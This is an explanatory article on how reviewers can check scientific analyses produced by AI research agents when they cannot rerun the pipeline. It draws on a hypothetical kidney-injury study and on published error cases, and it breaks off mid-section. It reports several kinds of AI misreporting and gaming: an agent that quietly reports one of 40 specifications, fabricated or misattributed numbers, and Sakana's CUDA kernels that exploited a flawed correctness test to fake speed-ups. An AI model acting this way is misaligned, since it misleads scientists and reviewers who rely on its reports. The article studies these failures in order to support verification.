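# Evaluating AI-generated scientific analyses when reviewers cannot rerun the pipeline

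## What a reviewer of an AI-run analysis sees, and what stays hidden

An AI research agent is a language model that writes and runs code, reads the results and reports them, with little or no human help between steps. Scientists use such agents to clean data, fit statistical models, draw plots and draft papers. A reviewer then has to decide whether to rely on the work. This may be a journal referee, a supervisor, a drug regulator or a colleague who wants to build on it. By default, the reviewer receives the report (text, tables, plots and summaries), while the pipeline (everything between the raw data and the reported result) stays on the computer where the agent ran.

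Reviewers faced this gap long before AI, because human analysts also drop patients, try several models and write up one. But an agent can try many more models with very little effort from the researcher. A reader can also question a human analyst about a report, whereas *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the people who read an agent's report have often never seen the code, the logs or the intermediate files.

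### How many researchers work this way

The best counts of AI use in research come from the social sciences. In February and March 2026, Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). Of these, 81% had used generative AI somewhere in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent, a tool that writes and runs analysis code by itself, more than once a week. The share using agents that often was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 6% in public health. These figures are probably too high, because the survey team recruited people for a study that offered accounts with Claude, Anthropic's own model.

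Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers, reports that regular use then doubled, to 40% in October 2026. The researchers also gave two months of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to 400 people picked at random from those who had not yet taken up coding agents. This group later used AI more than the control group for data cleaning (34% against 25%), analysis (42% against 35%) and robustness checks (39% against 28%). The same agent may now produce both an analysis and the robustness checks that reviewers ask for to test it.

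The evidence for other fields is looser. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that nearly half use some form of AI every day, whether a specialised model or a chatbot. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

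A reviewer cannot assume that the author checked the code. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts that researchers wrote in mid-2025, each about one programming task for which they had used an AI tool. The researchers mentioned running the code in 52.8% of the accounts, automated tests in 3%, and review by another person in 2%. The true rates may be higher, because people leave things out of survey answers. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, looked at conversations from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics, and found that the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. They may have done more checking outside the chat, and the scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed do report spending substantial time on checking.

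### The kidney-injury example

Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether a drug raises the risk of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. A researcher gives an AI agent the records of 60,000 patients and leaves it to answer the question unsupervised. The agent returns a short report with a methods paragraph, a plot of two diverging curves, and the finding that patients on the drug had a 21% higher risk (p = 0.03). The agent tried 40 specifications, each a complete set of analytic choices (sample, variables, model and test), but reported only one.

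The agent first cleaned the data by merging duplicate records and dropping everyone who had no blood test of kidney function before treatment. The reviewer sees one sentence about this and a final count of 48,212 patients. The reviewer doesn't see the 11,788 records that the agent removed, how many each rule removed, or whether the agent set the rules before or after it first looked at the results. Doctors order fewer blood tests for healthier patients, so dropping untested patients could have skewed the results.

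The agent then wrote the code. The reviewer reads that it fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and adjusted for age, sex and other illnesses. The reviewer can't check whether the script actually does this, because the report doesn't include the script.

The reviewer sees only the final parameter values, such as how large a rise in creatinine (the blood marker for kidney function) counts as an injury and how many days after the first dose are included. A seven-day window therefore looks like the natural choice, even if the agent tried and dropped others.

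The agent ran the analysis 40 times, once for each combination of two definitions of kidney injury, two time windows, five groups of patients and two lists of adjustments. The reviewer sees only one of these runs. The agent left the other 39, the discarded runs, out of its report.

The agent chose to report one of 40 results, the one for patients over 65, seven days after the first dose. In the report, this looks like the question the agent had set out to answer. The report doesn't mention the other 39 results or explain why the agent preferred this one.

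Finally, the agent wrote up the results, copying numbers from its output files into sentences, rounding them and captioning the plot. The reviewer sees the polished text but cannot tell which file a number came from.

### What p = 0.03 means, and when it stops meaning it

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference between the groups at least as large as the one in the data if the drug had no effect on the kidneys. Here it is 3%. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less. A significant result is a false positive if there is no true effect.

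The 3% holds only for an analysis that somebody fixed before looking at the data. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) writes the guarantee as Pr(p ≤ α) ≤ α. If there is no effect, a fixed analysis yields a p-value of 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time, and likewise for any other threshold α. The guarantee can fail once the agent chooses the analysis after seeing the data.

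Their smallest example has two candidate analyses. The agent reports the first with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's p-value, so it reports that analysis 90% of the time when p is 0.10 and 20% of the time when p is 0.80. This is a fairly mild preference for small p-values. Yet if there is no effect, p is at or below 0.05 in 9.75% of the cases where the agent reports that analysis, instead of 5%. This happens without any calculation error, and the agent need not have searched for a significant result. Forty candidates and a strong preference for the smallest p-value inflate false positives much more. The chance of at least one would be about 87% if the 40 analyses were independent, though analyses of the same patients are not.

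Getting the same number twice therefore proves less than it seems to. A result is *reproducible* if the same data and the same analysis give it again, *robust* if it survives other defensible analyses of the same data, and *replicable* if a new study with new data also finds it. The kidney result is reproducible, because running the agent's final script on the same records gives 0.03 again. It might still disappear with a 30-day window or in another hospital group's records. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes an AI workflow that tests reproducibility first, by repeating a paper's original calculations, and then robustness, by varying them.

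### Four ways the report can be wrong

Fabrication is reporting a number or a piece of work that was never produced. For example, the methods paragraph might contain the sentence "Excluding patients on dialysis did not change the result" when the agent never ran that analysis. Misattribution is attaching a real number to the wrong run, metric or experiment, as when the agent computes 0.03 for the seven-day window and the report gives it as the result for 30 days. Alfaqeeh and colleagues insist on the distinction because the two errors call for different checks. A misattributed number is in the agent's files under another heading, while an invented one may not be in them at all. In the benchmark the researchers studied, about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed.

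In the original story, the agent engaged in selective reporting. It chose which specification to report after seeing the results and did not disclose this, which can happen even when every number in the report is correct.

A coding error is a separate kind of problem because it can occur in a report that is honest and complete. Suppose one hospital records creatinine in micromoles per litre and the others use milligrams per decilitre. The same blood sample gives a number about 88 times as large in micromoles per litre. The script counts any rise of 0.3 as a kidney injury, which is reasonable in milligrams per decilitre but far too low a threshold in micromoles per litre, so at that hospital even a tiny rise counts as an injury. If its doctors also prescribe the drug more than doctors elsewhere, the drug will look dangerous. The report matches the result files, and the result files match the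 code's output, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. To find it, someone has to read the code with the units in mind or rebuild the analysis separately.

Agents catch many of their own mistakes, but mainly the conspicuous ones. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with chatbots. The agents removed almost all of the loud failures, in which the script crashes or leaves out a result, but only about half of the silent ones, in which the script runs and returns a wrong value.

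### Five levels of access

The materials supplied with the report determine how many of these faults a reviewer can hope to find. Each row of the table adds to the rows above it.

| Access | What the reviewer can newly check in the kidney case | What can still stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Report alone | Whether the totals add up, and whether the p-value fits the other figures | Anything that leaves the text consistent |
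| Result files added | Whether 0.03 is in the output, and which run it belongs to | Errors in the code; runs whose files the agent deleted |
| Code and data added | The mix-up of units; how the result changes with a 30-day window | The 39 discarded runs, if only the final script survives |
| Full run log added | All 40 runs, and the order in which the agent made its decisions | Anything that happened outside the log, or that nobody notices in it |
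| Independent rerun | Whether somebody else, starting from the raw data, gets the same answer | Flaws in the data themselves |

Reviewers who see only finished outputs are much more likely to notice a contradiction than an omission. In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Waks and Glocker (2026) built eight pairs of small study packages, one sound and one with a planted fault, and showed them one at a time to 18 AI judges. When a fault left a contradiction inside the package, such as a claim about outside populations that rested only on internal data, 16 to 18 judges flagged it. Two other faults were omissions, and few judges caught them. Two noticed that a package didn't say how the data had been split, and one noticed that a results file was missing. The judges had been told to abstain when they lacked information, and none declared a faulty package clean, so they were more often unable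 to decide than misled.

Eight home-made pairs are a small sample, but the reasoning behind the result does not depend on them. If two studies produce identical packages, both without a certain file, and only one study's approved plan required that file, a reader who has only the packages has no basis for passing one and failing the other. Waks and Glocker give the example of a plan for 24 runs of which 20 succeed. Those 20 may look consistent to anyone who does not know that 24 were planned. The 39 discarded kidney analyses are missing in the same way.

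Result files help a reviewer catch misattributed numbers only if the reviewer traces each number to the right run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested a simpler check, which searched for the value anywhere in the agent's files, and it accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers.

The run log is the time-ordered record of every command, result and decision, including those that never reached the report. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a fairly thorough one. The agent commits its plans before the experiments that use them, and it can add to the records but not rewrite them. The records include a timeline of events, every human input, and each call to an outside model with its request, response and cost. A single command regenerates all the reported numbers without calling an AI model again. Such a log is useful only if the agent cannot tamper with it, an assumption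 Waks and Glocker state for their own scheme.

Even a full record does not guarantee that anyone will find an error. In a test in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), AI auditors searched the records of finished AI projects for errors that the researchers had planted in the claims. One planted error lowered the reported rate at which a model confused two rare classes from 43% to 34%. Only five of nine auditors caught it, because the true value was in a notebook's output rather than the main results table.

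Most reviewers never see the log. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 AI research systems and found that developers released code for 83% of them, but execution traces or the random seeds needed to repeat a run for only 38%. These developers were writing papers about their own systems, and the figures give no reason to expect that a scientist who uses an agent for a kidney study would share more.

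### Why the independent rerun often cannot happen

Large-scale reruns have become feasible where data and code are public. Schwartz and colleagues ran their workflow on 4,452 published replication packages from five economics journals.

Privacy rules usually prevent a hospital group from sharing its records with a referee, who may then get the code but no data to run it on.

The pipeline may also contain a model that outsiders cannot use. For example, the agent may have used a commercial language model to check the doctors' notes for signs of kidney trouble. The company can change or retire that model, and may never have let anyone run it on their own machines. The records of a run may be unavailable too. *Scientific Agents* (2026), a study of whether profession-specific instructions help AI models with scientific tasks, was published without its analysis scripts, raw outputs or transcripts,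 and it acknowledges that readers cannot regenerate the estimates. Even the study's private archive lacks the full record for eight of 420 runs.

The amount of computing a reviewer needs depends on what they want to repeat. The final script often takes little, but the search that led to it takes much more. In the experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues with the largest gap, choosing an analysis took about 157,000 times as long as running its code. At that ratio, a script that runs in a tenth of a second would follow more than four hours of searching. A reviewer can therefore quickly confirm that the script gives 0.03, but learns nothing about the other 39 specifications by doing so. To find out by rerunning how the agent made its choice, the reviewer would have to rerun the agent more than once, since it may choose differently each time.

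Reviewers also run short of time, even when everything else is available. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) reports that independent evaluators of the AI Scientist, a system that produces whole research papers, spent hours tracing code and logs to work out what the system had actually optimised for. This took them almost as much effort as doing the research themselves would have. The paper proposes calling an agent's work auditable only if checking a claim takes far less effort than producing it. The kidney analysis could fail that test even with all 40 runs on file, if a reviewer can find the other 39 only by reading the entire log.

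## Published errors that reviewers missed and outsiders later found

Outsiders have found serious errors in published analyses without seeing the whole pipeline, working from a posted data file, a borrowed spreadsheet or the plots in an appendix. The six cases here come from medicine, economics, structural biology, chemistry and computing. Human analysts did the analysis in four, and AI systems did much of it in the other two. Four of the six reports had passed peer review at a journal. The economics paper appeared in a journal's conference issue, which was not peer reviewed, and the computing one was a company's technical report.

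### Duke University's cancer-drug predictors

In 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University reported a way to predict which chemotherapy drug would help a given patient. For each drug, they compared laboratory-grown cancer cells that were especially sensitive or resistant to it, and picked out the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups. They then used those genes to build a model that classified patients' tumours. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) reports that the 2006 paper had 212 citations by August 2009.

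Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes were statisticians in Texas whose colleagues wanted to use the method. The Duke papers didn't explain clearly which cells the team had used for each predictor or how it had processed the data. The data file the team posted for one drug, doxorubicin, had no gene or sample names. But the original measurements of the cancer cells were public, as were Duke's modelling software, gene lists and heatmaps (coloured grids of gene activity).

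The Duke team reported testing its doxorubicin predictor on 122 patients, 23 of them sensitive to the drug and 99 resistant. The public dataset it cited also had 122 patients, but 94 were sensitive and 28 resistant. To explain this mismatch, an early clue to the error, Baggerly and Coombes matched all 8,958 unlabelled rows of Duke's file exactly to the public cell data. This identified the cells and showed that the sensitive and resistant labels were reversed. The "sensitive" group even included a cell line named for its resistance to the drug. A predictor built on reversed labels would steer patients towards a drug that was unlikely to help them. In the test data, only 84 of the 122 patient samples were distinct, and some samples appeared once as sensitive and again as resistant.

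For another drug, cisplatin, the published genes did not separate the sensitive cells from the resistant ones. When Baggerly and Coombes took each gene's values from the next row of the table, the cells split cleanly into two groups. They then guessed which cells Duke had used and changed the guess one cell at a time, keeping changes that brought the software's gene list closer to the published one, until the software reproduced the paper's heatmap exactly. After the one-row shift, 41 of the 45 listed genes matched. The other four were DNA-repair entries that the paper had singled out as a biological reason to believe the predictor. The software had not selected them, and two were not on the chip that produced the data.

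A later paper, on the drug temozolomide, contained a plain misattribution. Its heatmap was identical to the one already published for cisplatin.

Baggerly, Coombes and a colleague had published their first objections in 2007. Potti and Nevins replied that their approach was "reproducible and robust". They later replaced the doxorubicin file with a list of 95 samples, but only 80 were distinct, and six were still labeled both sensitive and resistant. Meanwhile, a clinical trial was using a predictor to assign lung cancer patients to cisplatin or pemetrexed, and the pemetrexed labels were also reversed.

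Duke suspended its trials in October 2009, restarted them after a review, and ended them in 2010 after *The Cancer Letter* reported that Potti had falsely claimed a Rhodes scholarship. *Nature Medicine* retracted the 2006 paper in 2011. In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed research misconduct. Years earlier, Baggerly and Coombes had shown that the results were wrong, but they could not tell from the files whether anyone had meant to deceive.

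### Reinhart and Rogoff on debt and growth

The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in 2010 that growth was much lower in countries with very high public debt. They calculated that, among 20 advanced economies since the Second World War, those with debt above 90% of GDP shrank by an average of 0.1% a year. Politicians who wanted to cut public spending often cited the paper. Robert Pollin, who later criticised it, gave the US congressman Paul Ryan, the British chancellor George Osborne and the European commissioner Olli Rehn as examples in an article for the LSE.

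Readers had the averages but not the spreadsheet that produced them. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, repeatedly failed to reproduce the figures. The World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) recounts that his teachers, Pollin and Michael Ash, at first assumed the mistake was his. Herndon then asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their working spreadsheet, and they sent it in early April 2013.

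The reply came within weeks. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, put average growth above the 90% line at 2.2%, not −0.1%. They named three causes:

- A formula in the spreadsheet left out five countries, including Belgium, which had spent 25 years above the line.
- The calculation omitted some early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when debt was high and growth was mostly good.
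- Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's years first and then gave every country equal weight, however many years it had spent above the line.

Each of these on its own would have lowered the average by only about 0.3 percentage points, from 2.2% to 1.9%. Together they lowered it by 2.3 points because they compounded each other. New Zealand had five years above the line, with average growth of 2.6%. Omitting four of them left only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Weighting countries equally then made that year count for a seventh of the final result, as much as 19 years of British data.

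"Growth in a Time of Debt" reported average growth of −0.1% for advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP. The World Economic Forum's guide attributed this figure to "a basic Excel error", as many people still do. Correcting the formula raises it only to about 0.3%. Restoring the missing years as well raises it to 1.9%, and also counting every year equally raises it to 2.2%, so a reviewer who found only the formula error would have missed most of the problem.

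Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that the formula was wrong. They denied excluding data selectively, explaining that their dataset still had gaps when they wrote the paper, and they defended the weighting. They also said they had written of "association" and not "causality", a defence the New Statesman considered fair in *Reinhart and Rogoff*. In the corrected figures, growth is still somewhat lower when debt is above 90%, at 2.2% against 3.2% for debt between 60% and 90%, but it no longer drops suddenly below zero. Pollin was still answering objections to the replication in January 2014, in his *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication*. Having the spreadsheet settled the dispute over the formula but could not settle the choice of weights, which is a question of robustness.

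### Geoffrey Chang's protein structures

In 2001, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published the structure of MsbA, a protein that moves fatty molecules across the membranes of bacteria. The group used X-ray crystallography, in which researchers scatter X-rays off a crystal of the protein and work out the positions of its atoms from the resulting pattern of spots. The group went on to publish more structures, and the five papers were cited over 720 times, according to The Scientist's *Retracted structures*.

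The mistake was in a program that Chang's laboratory used to convert its measurements. Many of the diffraction spots come in pairs, and the small difference in brightness within a pair helps to tell a structure from its mirror image. The program swapped the two columns of values, which reversed the sign of every difference, so the group built its model from a mirror image of the true map. Neither referees nor readers had the program's source code.

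Other researchers had the published structures, the structures of related proteins, and biochemical experiments that did not fit. Some were sure something was wrong, and one told The Scientist that they "knew it was wrong but couldn't prove why". The images were fairly blurred, so it was hard to see that parts of the protein twisted the wrong way.

In 2006, Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher in Zurich published a higher-resolution crystal structure of a related bacterial protein that was incompatible with Chang's structure. Chang rechecked his data and found the swapped columns. He and his colleagues retracted all five papers.

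Chang told The Scientist that about ten lines of code had caused the wrong structure, and that he had trusted the program's output as he would a social security number. "I didn't question it then," he said. Running the same program on the same measurements would have given the same wrong structure every time. A reviewer could have caught the error by reading the code or by processing the raw measurements with different software.

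### Surgisphere's hospital data

On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published an analysis of about 96,000 patients with Covid-19 in 671 hospitals on six continents. It reported that patients given hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, malaria drugs that many doctors were then trying, had died more often and had more heart rhythm disturbances. The World Health Organization suspended its trials of the drugs (TheJournal.ie, 2020).

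The records came from Surgisphere, a small Chicago company run by Sapan Desai, one of the paper's four authors. The paper did not identify the hospitals, and readers could not get the data. Surgisphere had also supplied the data for a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In its retraction, quoted by ContagionLive, that paper's authors acknowledged that not all of them had been given access to the raw data, so some of them were not much better able to check the work than a referee.

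Critics had only the published tables and what they knew about the pandemic. *The Guardian* reported that the hydroxychloroquine study counted 73 deaths in Australian hospitals by 21 April, when the official national total was 67. Surgisphere said it had mistakenly classified an Asian hospital as Australian, and *The Lancet* printed a correction. More than 100 clinicians and scientists signed an open letter asking for independent validation, according to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study* (2020).

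The three other authors then arranged an outside review, with Desai's consent. The reviewers were to establish where the records came from, confirm that the database was complete, and repeat the analysis. Surgisphere, citing confidentiality, refused to hand over the full dataset, its contracts with hospitals or its full audit report, and the reviewers withdrew. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) retracted the *Lancet* paper within two weeks of publication, and the *New England Journal* paper was retracted the same day. Desai declined to comment on the retraction, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Authors retract Lancet study indicating hydroxychloroquine was linked with higher death rates* (2020).

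No outsider ever saw the analysis, so no outsider found the fault in it. The refusal to share the records doesn't show that they were invented, since real hospital contracts often forbid sharing. The three authors retracted the paper because they could no longer vouch for the result. When the reviewers gave up, they had no way to tell whether the claim about the drug was true.

### The A-Lab's new materials

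The A-Lab is an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California. Software proposes recipes for inorganic compounds, robots mix and heat the powders, and machine-learning models judge from X-ray measurements whether the intended compound has formed. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published by the lab's developers in *Nature* in November 2023, reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

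Each crystal structure scatters X-rays into a characteristic pattern of peaks. Chemists identify a powder by adjusting a model structure until its calculated pattern fits the measured one, a technique called Rietveld refinement. Software at the A-Lab used the same technique. The paper's supplement showed a plot of each fit but not how well already known compounds would have fitted the same peaks, and a good fit to the target is weak evidence if a known compound fits equally well.

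Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the fits on social media (Chemistry World, 2024). Leslie Schoop at Princeton contacted him, and their groups went through all the compounds together. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe how they recovered the data from the published images. Their digitising software could not pick out the green dots that marked the measurements, so they traced the fitted curve and the curve showing the difference between the measurements and the fit, then added the two together. They admit that the recovered data were poorer than the originals, but they were good enough to fit other structures.

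Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four faults in 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab had classed as full successes. (Their 36 excludes seven partial successes and includes two made with human help.)

| Fault | Compounds affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit was so poor that it could not support any identification | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit was not the one originally predicted | 8 |
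| The prediction had the metal atoms in a regular order, but nothing in the pattern showed that order | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already in the literature | 3 |

The most common problem was that the A-Lab reported ordered compounds without evidence that they were ordered. Two metals in a crystal can occupy separate, regularly arranged positions, or they can share the same positions at random. The database used to select the A-Lab's targets contained only ordered versions, and many of the lab's "new" compounds were ordered versions of known disordered ones. For a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, order should have produced an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the published plot had none. For another compound, the peak that would have shown order was at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's measurements started at 10. Five more compounds were probably related to Naples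 yellow, a pigment known to the ancient Egyptians. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the work with Yan Zeng, replied in December 2023 with extra data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He acknowledged that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

More than two years later, in January 2026, *Nature* published a correction in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes out of 57. They then refitted the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40; the other four were inconclusive. Referees checked this reanalysis.

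The two sides still disagree about what counts as making the target. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), counts a partly disordered version as a success, while Leeman and colleagues treat it as a different and usually known material. The authors' claim that the robots generally made something close to the target has held up better than their claim of novelty, which had attracted most of the attention and which they have given up. But the summary line above the corrected paper in the PubMed Central archive still has "41 novel compounds", and a 2026 review, *Linking Synthetic Materials Chemistry to Electrocatalytic Performance*, repeats the figure of 41 previously unreported compounds.

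### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system writes CUDA kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana reported kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Clark (2025) noted the claim that week in *Import AI 401*.

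The system wrote many candidate kernels, tested whether each gave the right answer, timed the ones that passed, and used the fastest to write more. The reported speed-ups depended on the correctness test, which was flawed. Some kernels exploited the way the test program handled memory to avoid the check on their answers, so a kernel could skip the work and still be timed as very fast.

Sakana published far more than most authors do. Lange and his colleagues released the best kernels and a dataset of all the others with the report, so anyone with a suitable chip could run them. Users on X did so within days, and one measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a large speed-up. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* (2025), Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle bug in the original code and noticed that Sakana had run its benchmark twice "with wildly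 different results", a discrepancy that could be seen without running any code.

In a statement the same week, printed in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana acknowledged the memory exploit and other loopholes and apologised to readers.

In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a reworked system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the usual benchmark for such kernels. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with known flaws. On the flawed tasks, some kernels had achieved fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. In some of these tasks, the correct outputs were so close to zero that rounding errors could be larger than the outputs themselves. In others, the output hardly changed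 with the input, so a kernel could pass without doing the real computation. These figures describe the later system, so we cannot use them to determine how much of the original claim was real.

Lange and colleagues also trained AI verifiers to spot broken kernels before running them. On small sets of about 30 kernels each, the verifiers were right about 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error. The original archive is still used, with precautions. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares new kernels with Sakana's on 59 problems. For each problem, it uses the fastest supposedly correct Sakana kernel in which a detector found no signs of gaming.

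### What made each discovery possible

| Case | First sign of trouble | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Duke | Patient counts that nearly reversed those in the source data | Posted files, matched against public data |
| Reinhart and Rogoff | Failure to reproduce the averages | The authors' spreadsheet |
| Chang | Conflict with related proteins and biochemical experiments | Another laboratory's structure, then Chang's own check of his data |
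| Surgisphere | More deaths in Australia than the official total | Nothing; the authors retracted after the company refused an audit |
| A-Lab | Poor fits in the published plots | New fits to data traced from those plots |
| AI CUDA Engineer | Two benchmark runs that disagreed | Running the released kernels |

In most of these cases, the report already contained the first sign of the error, but readers needed outside knowledge to recognize it. The Australian death count looks unremarkable to a reader who doesn't know the official figure. Palgrave could object to the A-Lab's fits because he knew which compounds chemists had already made. Checking whether a paper's own numbers add up would not have caught either problem, since both reports could be internally consistent and still conflict with known facts.

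Suspecting an error was seldom enough to identify it. Researchers doubted Chang's structures for years without finding the mistake, and Herndon could not explain the growth figures until he had the spreadsheet. With the right file, the work went quickly. In the Duke case, Baggerly and Coombes had to reconstruct steps that a short script and a labelled table would have shown at once. They call this work "forensic bioinformatics" and describe it as time-consuming, and few referees could do it for an ordinary submission.

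Access to the original code does not help much if the reviewer only reruns it. Chang's program would have repeated its mistake, and Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet would have returned −0.1% again. Sakana's own test program had already passed the faulty kernels. Outsiders made progress when they used something the original analysts had not, such as a different measurement, another way of fitting the data or a separate test. An AI agent that checks its work with its own script has the same weakness as a reviewer who only reruns the code.

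None of the six discoveries depended on finding a discarded run. Herndon and colleagues did find omitted data, but they could see the gap in the spreadsheet. In the kidney example, the 39 unreported analyses would leave no reversed labels, impossible counts or bad fits, so the methods that worked in these six cases would probably miss them.

### Why the cases give no error rate

All six cases are here because somebody found the problem, so they are a poor guide to how often such problems occur or which kinds are most common. Suppose 100 published papers contain a shifted column and another 100 report only the best of 40 runs. If outsiders catch 20 papers in the first group and one in the second, shifted columns will seem 20 times as common to the public, although both problems are equally common.

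Fame also affects which errors people find. These papers influenced cancer trials, government budgets and the response to a pandemic, or announced a striking success for AI, so skilled people had reasons to spend weeks on them. An ordinary paper with the same bug might never get that attention. The cases also cannot show whether AI systems make more errors than human analysts. Outsiders found the CUDA error within days, but Sakana had released the kernels to people who could run them immediately, and a laboratory that releases nothing may have worse errors that nobody has found. To estimate an error rate, researchers must choose papers before knowing which contain errors, as the large rerun projects try to do.

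## Large-scale attempts to rerun published analyses

Several teams have rerun the analyses in hundreds of social science papers to estimate how often published results fail. In the summer of 2026, people used AI agents to check more than two thousand machine-learning papers. Most of these projects test only whether results are reproducible.

### How often outsiders can rerun a paper at all

The broadest sample comes from SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) drew a stratified random sample of 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals across economics, political science, psychology, sociology, education and business. The team searched for each paper's data and code in the paper, in online archives and on the authors' websites,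 then emailed the authors for whatever was missing.

Researchers obtained the authors' data for only 146 of 600 papers (24%), and they also had the code for 122 of those. They obtained only the code for another 24 papers, and neither data nor code for the remaining 430 (72%).

Analysts then tested 145 papers, including some that had no shared data but whose datasets could be rebuilt from the original source. A result counted as precisely reproduced if every statistic matched, such as the sample size, the effect and the p-value. It counted as approximately reproduced if everything came within 15% of the original and the p-value moved by no more than 0.05. A paper with four tested claims, three of which reproduced, counted as three-quarters of a paper. On this count, 53% of the papers reproduced precisely and 72% at least approximately, but the rates depended heavily on the materials available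 to the analysts.

| What the analysts had | Papers (rounded) | Reproduced precisely | Precisely or approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83 | 75% | 88% |
| Authors' data, no code | 22 | 43% | 73% |
| Original source data only | 40 | 11% | 38% |

Even if a referee of the kidney study could get the raw hospital records, they would have to repeat the agent's data cleaning from one sentence in the methods paragraph. SCORE's analysts rarely got exactly the published numbers that way (bottom row).

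"Approximately reproduced" is also a generous standard. If the kidney effect came out 15% smaller with the same margin of error, its p-value would rise from 0.03 to about 0.065. The result would no longer be statistically significant, but SCORE would still count it as approximately reproduced. When several teams had tried to reproduce the same claim, the project also chose between their results using rules that favoured successful reproductions.

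The overall rate is 72% if the papers nobody could test are left out, and 17.5% if they are counted as failures. Miske and colleagues think the higher figure may be closer to how often papers report their results accurately, while the lower one is the share that outsiders could confirm. We can't tell from either figure how many of the 454 papers without the authors' data are wrong. Authors who can still find their files may be more careful than those who cannot, in which case 72% would be too high an estimate for the papers without data.

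Anyone can download the European Social Survey, which covers attitudes in many European countries, so an outsider mainly needs the code to rerun a study based on it. For a paper in *Royal Society Open Science*, Daniel Krähmer, Laura Schächtele and Katrin Auspurg of LMU Munich emailed the researchers behind more than 1,000 articles that used the survey to ask for their code. Only 35% supplied it, according to AlphaGalileo's *Improving reproducibility of social science research*. The rest did not reply, could no longer find the code or had never archived it.

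The Munich team then randomly selected 100 of the articles with code and tried to reproduce 699 results. About half matched. For 23%, the materials were too incomplete or too poorly documented, and for 26% the numbers differed. The team estimates that about 18% of all results were exactly reproducible, which is roughly the 35% of authors who sent code multiplied by the half of results that matched. Many of the differences were small, and the team found no evidence of systematic bias. But readers could not reconstruct most of these analyses even with the same public survey data, because the authors' choices of respondents and variables are in the code.

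### Code that runs, gives the published number and is wrong

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) covers 110 papers published in 2022 or 2023, 79 in economics and 31 in political science. These papers should be easy to rerun because they came from 12 leading journals that require authors to post their data and code. The Institute for Replication, which led the project, recruited some analysts directly and others through "replication games", one-day events where small teams choose a paper from a shortlist. Teams spent an average of 13 working days on a paper.

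In one large-scale attempt, researchers reproduced the published results in about 85% of cases. They fixed broken file paths and installed missing software packages themselves, and did not count these problems as failures.

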